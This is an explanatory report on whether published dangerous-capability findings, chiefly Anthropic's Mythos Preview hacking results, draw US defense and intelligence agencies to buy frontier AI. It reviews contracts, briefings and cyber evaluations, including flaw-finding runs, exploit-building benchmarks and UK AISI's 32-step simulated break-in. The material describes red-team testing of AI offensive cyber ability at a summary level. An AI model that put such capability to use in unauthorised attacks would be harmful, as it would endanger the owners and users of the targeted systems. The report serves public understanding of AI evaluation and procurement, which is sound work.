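# Dangerous AI capability findings as selling points to defense and intelligence agencies

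## How a danger report can interest a defense or intelligence agency

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was using the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was defending that decision in court.

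A handful of frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, build the most capable general AI models. They test these models for dangerous abilities, chiefly hacking and help with biological weapons, and publish some of what they find. Most readers take such findings as warnings, but an agency whose duties include breaking into foreign networks, or keeping foreign intruders out of its own, has reason to see the model as a useful tool.

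### Danger findings and danger thresholds

A danger finding is a result, published or shared in a briefing, showing that a model can do something harmful. Developers produce most of these findings. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does this work. It had about 15 researchers in September 2025 and runs thousands of tests in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025).

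Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described models that had reached undergraduate level in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but that did not yet pose what the company would consider a substantially higher risk to national security. Thirteen months later, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

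Findings reach agencies through several channels. The most public is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities and test results. Developers also summarize the main findings in blog posts and brief officials privately. Anthropic told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that it had briefed senior US officials on its new model's offensive and defensive abilities before the launch, and Fortune (2026) relayed an Axios report that the company had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

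Governments also run their own tests, through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their published results let outsiders check a developer's account against government measurements, but that check may be weakening in the United States. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If those reports are right, more of the evidence will be shared in briefings that only officials and the company see.

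A danger threshold is a level in a developer's own safety policy that triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI calls its upper levels "High" and "Critical". Anthropic numbers its levels, and in 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which is for models that significantly help a user obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Goldman, Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy, and added filters that block answers about such weapons. Anthropic called the move "precautionary and provisional", so a model can carry the label before anyone has firmly shown the danger.

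The safeguards matter more to an agency than the danger label does. Once a developer blocks a dangerous ability in the version it sells to everyone, or holds the model back, an agency that wants the ability has to ask the developer for special access. A threshold that protects the public therefore also lets the developer decide who can use the ability.

### The buyers

A danger report could interest several kinds of agency. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys AI for the whole military, and Breaking Defense (2025) described its award to OpenAI as covering both back-office work and frontline warfighting. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified US networks. Cyber Command runs the military's cyber operations. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Rudd (2026)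 promised to balance the "distinct roles" that come with the job. He has since set up a task force across the two organizations to get frontier models onto their most highly classified networks faster, according to a Politico report summarized in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

The wider intelligence community and its foreign partners are customers too. The journalist Jack Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic was working with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence by late 2023. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos Preview through UK AISI. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement, published by the NSA, calling for swift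 action on AI's effect on cyber risk.

Defense and intelligence agencies want some things from an AI model that consumers do not. Almost nobody who pays for a chatbot needs it to write working attack code, and most of those who do would be committing a crime. An agency can have legal authority to attack a foreign network, so a refusal that reassures the public may be a defect for the agency. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said the point of the military, at some scale, is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous." He would let his operators use a Chinese open-source model if they asked for one, but he ruled out any tool that acts with no human in the loop.

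Most agency uses of AI are more routine than this. Intelligence analysts read, sort and compare information, and Defense One (2026) reported that an official expects AI tools to soon let them weigh scattered pieces of it much faster than present methods, which can take days or weeks. Danger findings aren't needed to explain this demand, which has presumably led to some of the contracts that look to outsiders like purchases of a dangerous ability.

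### Demand for use and demand for defense

A danger report can create two kinds of demand. The first is demand for use, in which an agency wants the dangerous ability for its own operations. Cyber Command is a clear example, since Novotny's job is to bring AI into offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into or disrupting other parties' computer systems. Zero-days are valuable for this work because the target cannot yet have repaired the flaw. When a developer announces that a model finds thousands of them, an operator learns that they may have become easier to get. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, told Defense One for *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* that people in the offensive community would see "a huge potential" in Mythos.

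An agency may want the model for defense because it fears that others will have the same ability. The simplest example is the Department of Energy, a civilian department responsible for the electric grid. An administration official told Axios (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026) that the department worries about a Chinese attack on the grid, so it wants to use Anthropic's technology to find where power companies are vulnerable and help them prepare.

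The Pentagon also cites the misuse of AI as a reason to adopt it. Sutton (2026), testifying for the department before the House Armed Services Committee, cited Google's report that hostile actors were using its Gemini model at every stage of their cyber operations, and went on to call it "imperative" to adopt frontier AI "at speed". Google's report described misuse by real attackers, not a test result. The argument did not require the Pentagon to buy Gemini in particular, so fear of one developer's model can create demand for another's.

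A danger report can also create demand without leading to a sale. MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos a "national security moment" and ruled out the company as a vendor in the same appearance.

The two kinds of demand are hard to separate in practice, because a flaw in an adversary's network may also exist in an American one. Whoever finds it must choose between keeping it secret for an attack and getting it fixed, and Adamski expected "a real equity conversation" about that choice. The NSA appears to have both motives for using the same model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relayed a New York Times account in which current and former officials said that the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and was also evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in the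 networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Readers can seldom tell from a contract for "cybersecurity" which motive mattered more.

### Three claims that need different evidence

In April 2026 a Trump administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" over Mythos. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," the official told Axios, adding that it was working. The accusation combines three claims: that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, that it used the danger to attract government interest, and that agencies became interested as a result. Each could be true or false independently of the others. An agency might want a model because of a public finding that the developer never pitched to it. A developer might present its findings to agencies and get nowhere, or exaggerate them in the hope of sales that never come.

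Good evidence that danger findings make agencies want a model would be a request that follows a finding and refers to it. Something close happened in April 2026, when agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos after Anthropic announced it. But agencies wanted Anthropic's models well before that. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, that the company has said it put frontier models on classified US networks by June 2024. During the Pentagon's quarrel with the company, a Defense official told Axios that talks continued because "these guys are that good." The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that his agency wants "access to all the models". A June 2026 directive also requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, so these agencies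 would buy them with or without a danger finding.

Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so the models with the most alarming findings will tend to be the most useful ones for everything else. If demand rises after a finding, agencies may simply want a better model. The finding itself would be a more likely cause if agencies asked specifically for the cyber model, or for a version with fewer refusals, when an ordinary model with similar general skill was already available. If agencies adopted new models at the same rate with or without a danger finding, that would be strong evidence against the claim that such findings attract them.

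One claim is that developers present danger findings to agencies when they seek access or contracts. The strongest evidence would be a pitch or proposal that includes both a finding and an offer. Public documents provide only partial evidence. The Project Glasswing announcement reports the vulnerabilities, mentions continuing talks with US officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and offers to work with government. In its August 2025 statement on a new national security advisory council, Anthropic (2025) listed its Claude Gov models for national security customers and its $200 million Pentagon award, then discussed its tests for nuclear, biological and cyber risks in the next paragraph. One council member was a former NSA director of cybersecurity.

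Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sits in the company's policy division and has orders to publicize its results, an arrangement Goldman found unique among the large labs. Jen Weedon of Columbia University told her that it probably gives the company leverage in Washington and "shows how security and safety talk doubles as strategy." Jack Clark, the cofounder who runs the division, said he expected the team's work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems," though he said its main purpose was insight into safety.

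None of this shows whether the briefings were meant to sell the model, because a developer with no interest in sales would also brief the government. People would rightly criticize a company that found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and told no officials. Some of the offices briefed on Mythos were also poor sales prospects. CAISI tests models, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, still had no access to Mythos in late April, according to Axios. It would help to know who attended the briefings, whether anyone discussed terms or prices, and whether officials heard the same numbers as the public.

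The most serious accusation is that the prospect of agency sales leads developers to overstate danger. To support it, someone would have to show that a developer claimed more danger than independent testers measured, and that agency sales were the reason. The reason is harder to show, because developers have other audiences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of stoking fear to win favorable regulation, which Amodei calls "an outrageous lie". Alarm can also impress the public, as in what Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology. Some exaggerations don't start with a developer. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, arguing for mandatory testing, told a hearing that, according to Rudd, Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Social media users then stripped the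 remark of its context, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

Several facts count against the idea that developers exaggerate these dangers. Developers publish results that make their models look harmless or clumsy. Anthropic's tests with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency found that its models could not give away sensitive nuclear information, and one of its researchers told a hackers' convention in 2025 that Claude had made up answers in hacking contests. Exaggerating can also cost a developer money, because a model that crosses a danger threshold needs expensive safeguards and may earn less from a restricted release.

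The publicly known sums are also small. Anthropic's Pentagon award was capped at $200 million, less than half of one percent of the company's annualized revenue, which passed $47 billion in May 2026. But public totals may be incomplete. Many military AI awards use a type of agreement that the main federal spending website does not have to list, and Poulson found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with Cyber Command that had drawn almost no notice. A developer may also care less about the fee than about its standing with a government that can blacklist it.

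Independent testing would help most to settle the question, but some of it has to wait. For many of the flaws that Mythos found, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let others confirm later that the company had the details in April. It promised to release the specifics once a fix was in place. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is sensible, but it also means that an agency with the model on its own machines could check the claim months before the public could.

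## What US defense and intelligence agencies bought from AI developers, 2024 to 2026

US agencies began using frontier models almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Those early purchases show what agencies wanted from AI before the most alarming hacking results came out. There is little public information about them, and most of it comes from press releases, the Pentagon's daily contract notices and federal procurement data. In the table, the ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement, and the obligated amount is the money it has legally committed.

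| Date | Buyer | Supplier | Stated purpose | Ceiling | Obligated amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From June 2024 | Agencies with classified networks | Anthropic | Support for "warfighters" | Not announced | Not announced |
| November 2024 | Defense and intelligence agencies | Anthropic, through Palantir and Amazon | Data processing, document review | Not announced | Not announced |
| June 2025 | Pentagon's AI office | OpenAI | Prototypes for warfighting and back-office work | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
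| July 2025 | Pentagon's AI office | Anthropic, Google, xAI | The same | $200 million each | $1,999,998 each |
| October 2025 | Cyber Command | OpenAI | "AI platform training" | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| May 2026 | Defense Department | Eight technology firms | Data synthesis and decision support on classified networks | Not announced | Not announced |

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic says that its military work began in June 2024 and that it was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. In its announcements, it does not say who paid for that first deployment or how much.

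*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gives some idea of the work. It lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Of these, cyber operations are closest to the abilities described in dangerous capability findings, but Amodei did not specify whether the cyber work was offensive or defensive.

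In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense customers, to offer the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defense agencies. The models were available through Palantir's software, on servers with an Impact Level 6 security rating. That rating allows information classified up to the secret level, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Agencies presumably paid Palantir or Amazon for this access, which would explain why there is no Anthropic contract with a price.

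In their announcement, Anthropic and Palantir promised faster processing of large amounts of data, better detection of patterns, easier document review and help with urgent decisions. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that one American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours, and that Palantir was now giving the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage".

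He also called Palantir the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. The companies said Claude had reached Palantir's platform only that month, five months after the date Anthropic gives for its first military work, so the two claims may refer to different deployments.

A stated purpose like "document review" can understate how an agency ends up using a model. Poulson reported that Claude provided the language-model support for Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting system, during the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Readers of the 2024 announcement would have had no reason to expect this use, although its description of helping officials make time-sensitive decisions is broad enough to include it.

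### Government products and the Pentagon's four awards

In 2025 developers began offering versions of their models for government. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January, and Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, in June, according to R&D World. On June 16, OpenAI grouped its government business under the name OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis" and early information about future models so that agencies could plan for them.

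The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made its award to OpenAI the same day. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives the purpose as developing prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means administration. OpenAI's examples were improving health care for service members and their families, analyzing data on programs and purchases, and supporting "proactive cyber defense". The company added that every use had to follow its usage policies.

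The next day a CDAO official said more partnerships of this kind were coming, DefenseScoop reported. On July 14 the office made awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling and initial sum and nearly the same description. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, where a reader would expect xAI. The matching date, office and amount suggest that AIQ Phase is an xAI entity, but the notice does not link the two.

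The CDAO (2025) said the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task as well as planning it. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of planning a vacation, which an ordinary chatbot might do, while an agent could also book the hotels. The CDAO did not specify the mission areas.

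The companies used the awards to advertise. xAI announced its contract and the availability of its products to government customers together, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The new line, Grok for Government, included the Grok 4 model, search tools and custom models for national security, according to GovCon Wire's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches Grok For Government*. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), Google's vice president for federal business, called the company's award a "$200 million-ceiling contract", which was more careful than some headlines.

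### How a prototype award works, and why its ceiling is not revenue

All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* defines these as flexible, legally binding instruments that the Defense Department uses to fund research and prototypes without all the rules of a traditional contract. The Pentagon wants this flexibility partly for speed. It also helps attract companies that do not normally work for the military and have no staff to handle its accounting rules.

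The department invites proposals, signs an agreement with a company to build a prototype, and commits some money at the start. It can later add money and time, or let the agreement lapse. If the prototype works, the department may be able to buy the finished product without holding a new competition. In one example from the June 16 notices, the Navy awarded Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian mariners, without competition, under an exception for production work that follows a prototype. For an AI developer, the chance of a follow-on contract may be worth more than the prototype money.

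The department does not have to spend up to the ceiling of such an agreement. A large gap between the ceiling and the initial commitment is normal in Pentagon contracts. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Air Force announced a contract with a $2.18 billion ceiling to replace the electronics in its T-6A training aircraft and obligated about $8.8 million. A month later it announced a $464 million contract to maintain a base in Oklahoma and obligated $15,000.

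OpenAI's $1,999,998 was one percent of its $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense noted at the time that OpenAI was due to finish its work in about a year, while the headline totals of other large Pentagon technology contracts can cover as long as a decade. That schedule made it look as if the rest of the money might follow soon.

By the spring of 2026, the government had not committed the rest of the $200 million announced for OpenAI's prototype agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record last changed on March 31, 2026, still listed $2.0 million as the total obligated. It included the $200 million figure only in the text of the original announcement. The agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, and its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

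The other three agreements also stood at $2.0 million each, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase. Those entries date from August 2025, so they would not include any money the department added later. The four initial commitments totaled about $8 million, compared with the $800 million total in many reports. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon would reach $800 million only by exercising every option on all four contracts, "which isn't guaranteed".

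The $8 million excludes other contracts under which the CDAO was giving military staff access to commercial models through an Army system and through Maven. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that xAI's products became available through a federal purchasing schedule open to every agency. Spending by intelligence agencies may be secret. The prototype awards are therefore a poor measure of total demand, and the $200 million figure is even less reliable.

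### Cyber Command's OpenAI contract

In October 2025 Cyber Command signed its own $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI. Poulson called this OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, about 75 percent more than the roughly $2 million obligated under the company's $200 million award.

The procurement data support the comparison. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a one-year prototype agreement that began on October 16, 2025, worth $3.5 million, all of it obligated. So the contract with the much smaller headline figure had more money committed to it. "Payout" is slightly too strong, though, because an obligation is a commitment to pay, and the entry does not show how much Cyber Command has paid.

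The public record describes Cyber Command's $3.5 million purchase from OpenAI only as "AI platform training". This most likely means that OpenAI would teach staff to use an AI system, though it could also refer to training a model. Given the command's mission, the purchase could also have been for help with hacking. The price seems high for lessons in using a chatbot, and the command has reasons not to describe sensitive work in a public database. The record alone is not enough to determine what the command bought.

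People who knew both organizations may also have led Cyber Command to OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command and the NSA until 2024, sits on OpenAI's board. Poulson asked the company whether it had addressed any real or perceived conflict of interest and got no reply. Poulson presented no evidence that Nakasone had a part in the contract.

In March 2026 OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the company's services under a new agreement. The Cyber Command contract was active at the time. The promise did not obviously cover Cyber Command, which is a military command but shares its leader with the NSA.

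Few people noticed the contract, partly because the main federal spending website can omit such agreements. In early 2026, the database that did list them began redirecting visitors to a site that requires a login, according to Poulson. A researcher counting only the awards that made the news would have missed this one, which came from the agency that most clearly wanted to use the technology.

### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

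In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* lists eight firms: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early news reports counted six or seven. Noury, in Military Times, listed all but Oracle and noted the absence of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March.

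SpaceX is presumably on the list because of Grok, since xAI was its wholly owned subsidiary by February, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes an agreement for classified systems that the company had already reached about two months earlier.

The department said the eight firms would help it combine data, understand complex situations and make decisions, for any "lawful operational use". It gave no amounts and did not immediately answer Noury's question about financial terms. It reported that 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in five months, and that some tasks now took days instead of months.

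The department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but several are better known for selling chips or cloud computing than for building frontier models. Finding that a model has dangerous capabilities could not explain why the department needed Oracle's servers. The department also said it wanted a variety of suppliers to avoid depending on one, which is a reason to sign up many companies whatever their test results.

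### Whether danger findings appear in the award documents

The department's notices and releases for these awards were mostly about workflows, data and faster decisions, and none contained a dangerous capability finding. The CDAO came closest in July 2025, when it praised frontier companies for their work on "both the potential benefits and risks" of AI. In 2026 the department referred to "unprecedented emerging threats", but it did not connect them to any model or test.

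Anthropic came closer than the other companies to selling research on AI's dangers. In its announcement of the July 2025 award, it offered to help defense experts "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI" by drawing on its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities". This offer appealed to demand for defense against such uses, and it suggests that the expertise behind Anthropic's danger findings was part of what the company offered the Pentagon, though Anthropic did not mention any particular finding.

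The same announcement put much more emphasis on safety. Anthropic described its models as reliable and steerable and argued that its testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". A customer persuaded by that argument would be paying for a model it could control. Amodei made a related appeal in his 2026 statement, offering Anthropic's shutdown of Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to misuse Claude as proof of the company's loyalty. He did not present the attacks as a sign of what Claude could do for the military.

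The timing also makes it hard to attribute the 2025 awards to danger findings. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI for almost 18 months before approving it as an area for investment, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO had published a list of "warfighting" uses for AI in 2024. The Pentagon had been working toward these purchases for well over a year when Anthropic raised its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

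Still, a pitch based on danger would be more likely to appear in a proposal or a private briefing than in a press release. The absence of danger findings from these documents shows that neither side used such findings to justify the awards to the public, but it is much weaker evidence of what persuaded the officials who chose the companies.

Those officials may have relied heavily on what the companies told them. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf argued that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of a company's claims, and that the CDAO was instead treating commercial use as a reason to move faster. If she is right, a developer's own test results, whether reassuring or alarming, would have had more influence than usual because officials had little to compare them with.

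### What the four-firm comparison can show

The July 2025 awards allow a rough comparison because they had the same ceiling for four companies with very different records on danger findings. Anthropic had its Frontier Red Team and had just released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google had also published safety policies with danger thresholds and reported results from dangerous-capability tests. xAI had published much less. It had a draft risk policy, and it released Grok 4 without a system card days before the award.

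The CDAO awarded Anthropic and xAI the same amount, although Anthropic had published more findings about dangerous capabilities. This suggests that the CDAO was not rewarding companies for publishing such findings. xAI's award shows that a developer could win without a long record of them.

xAI may have been a special case, however. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) relayed a former Pentagon contracting official's remark that the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had recently worked for the Trump administration. Warren asked whether he had received "inappropriate or undue consideration", but she did not show that he had. If political connections did help xAI, its award tells us little about how the CDAO chose the other three.

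The identical amounts weaken the comparison further. The CDAO probably set a standard ceiling for each agreement, so the amounts probably do not reflect how much it wanted any one company's model. To learn whether danger findings helped a company get chosen, one would also need to compare the four winners with similar developers that applied and lost, but the Pentagon has not published a list of applicants.

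A comparison between companies would also miss any effect they shared. If officials read Anthropic's results on hacking or biological weapons and concluded that the military needed frontier AI from every leading American supplier, those results would have helped xAI as much as Anthropic, and the four awards would look the same as they do now.

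## What cyber danger tests measure and which agency missions they bear on

The Anthropic hacking results that officials read about in 2026 covered several different abilities. Some tests count the flaws a model finds in software. Others check whether it can turn a known flaw into a working attack, or carry out a simulated break-in from start to finish. How much an agency cares about each ability depends on its mission. An agency that protects government networks has to find weaknesses and close them before anyone else uses them. An agency that collects intelligence has to get into a foreign network and copy information, preferably undetected and for a long time. Other offensive cyber operations aim to disrupt the target and only have to stay hidden until the disruption begins.

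### Finding flaws

In a flaw-finding test, researchers ask a model to look for security weaknesses in a program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put each program in a container with no internet connection and had many copies of the model examine different files at once. Another copy then reviewed the reports and threw out trivial ones. The researchers used undiscovered flaws because a model might remember published ones. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, the system with the 27-year-old flaw, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

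Flaw-finding bears most directly on protecting networks, since a defender can fix a weakness without building an attack that uses it. UK AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a computing platform. For less than £150, one found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

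A flaw is less useful to an attacker until someone works out how to exploit it, so not all of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's announcement are usable weapons. Anthropic's researchers thought it would be hard to build a working attack from the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The model tried and failed to build one from a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

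### Outside checks on Anthropic's counts

In April 2026, Anthropic's evidence about the flaws' severity came from 198 reports. Its contractors reviewed them and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real but only 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. The model had therefore overrated about three in ten of the real flaws in that group.

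Anthropic chose and organized these reviewers. A more independent check came about five months after the launch from VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of reported flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but the ledger listed only 2,736, of which 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

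Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its assessed findings were real, partly because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed. But 245 is about 9 percent of the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic reported. The software's maintainers had not yet settled most of the other entries, so the rate could still change.

His evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers may underrate the severity of flaws in their own software, but Anthropic's reviewers had also lowered many of Claude's ratings.

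The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic asked people to trust its numbers but withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and partly supported him. In May, 21 organizations reported 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. A startup also claimed that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

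One of the hardest tests was curl, a file-transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The maintainers may already have fixed most of what an AI scanner could find. Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

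### Turning a flaw into a working attack

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. Exploit tests start with a known flaw and measure how far a model gets in using it. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts at building exploits from flaws it had found in Firefox, and two succeeded. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the company repeated the experiment.

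Academic researchers later built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of them. The only other model to do so succeeded on two, using a specially built setup. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to the test's creators, who verified the results.

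ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws from a wider range of software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The researchers turned off the software's extra security protections in the main version of this test, so the success rate would probably be lower on a normal machine.

Exploit-building matters most for offensive operations and intelligence collection, because both need a working way into a target's systems. The exploits must also be reliable, since an operator may get only one attempt at a real target. For one of the ExploitBench flaws, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using an approach that one of the test's creators had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

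The ability to write exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that much of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may come from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Garrity found Claude least accurate at judging severity, however, so the model may do this better than its predecessors and still exaggerate how severe flaws are.

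Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits, and only one focuses explicitly on defense. The public evidence is therefore strongest for the ability an offensive operator needs most. An agency that only wanted to defend its networks would have had much weaker evidence that it needed Mythos Preview rather than an earlier model and a larger budget.

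### UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack

Since 2023 the UK institute had used short exercises that each tested one hacking skill, and the best models had begun to master them. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. A real break-in requires many such skills in the right order, so the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones.

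The network has four sections and about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper that reused the institute's data. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. For each attempt, a model gets up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes.

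Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The following month AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. An agency that still relied on the April figures a month later would have underestimated the newer version.

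Of the tests discussed here, The Last Ones is closest to intelligence collection, because it ends with copying information the network's owner wants to protect. If a model passes, defenders could also use it to attack their own network and see how far it gets. UK AISI concluded narrowly from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access.

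### What a 30 percent success rate is worth

If every attempt had the same 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.7^n, or about 83 percent for five attempts. Someone testing their own network can keep trying, and each attempt costs little. A full-length run on the UK range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

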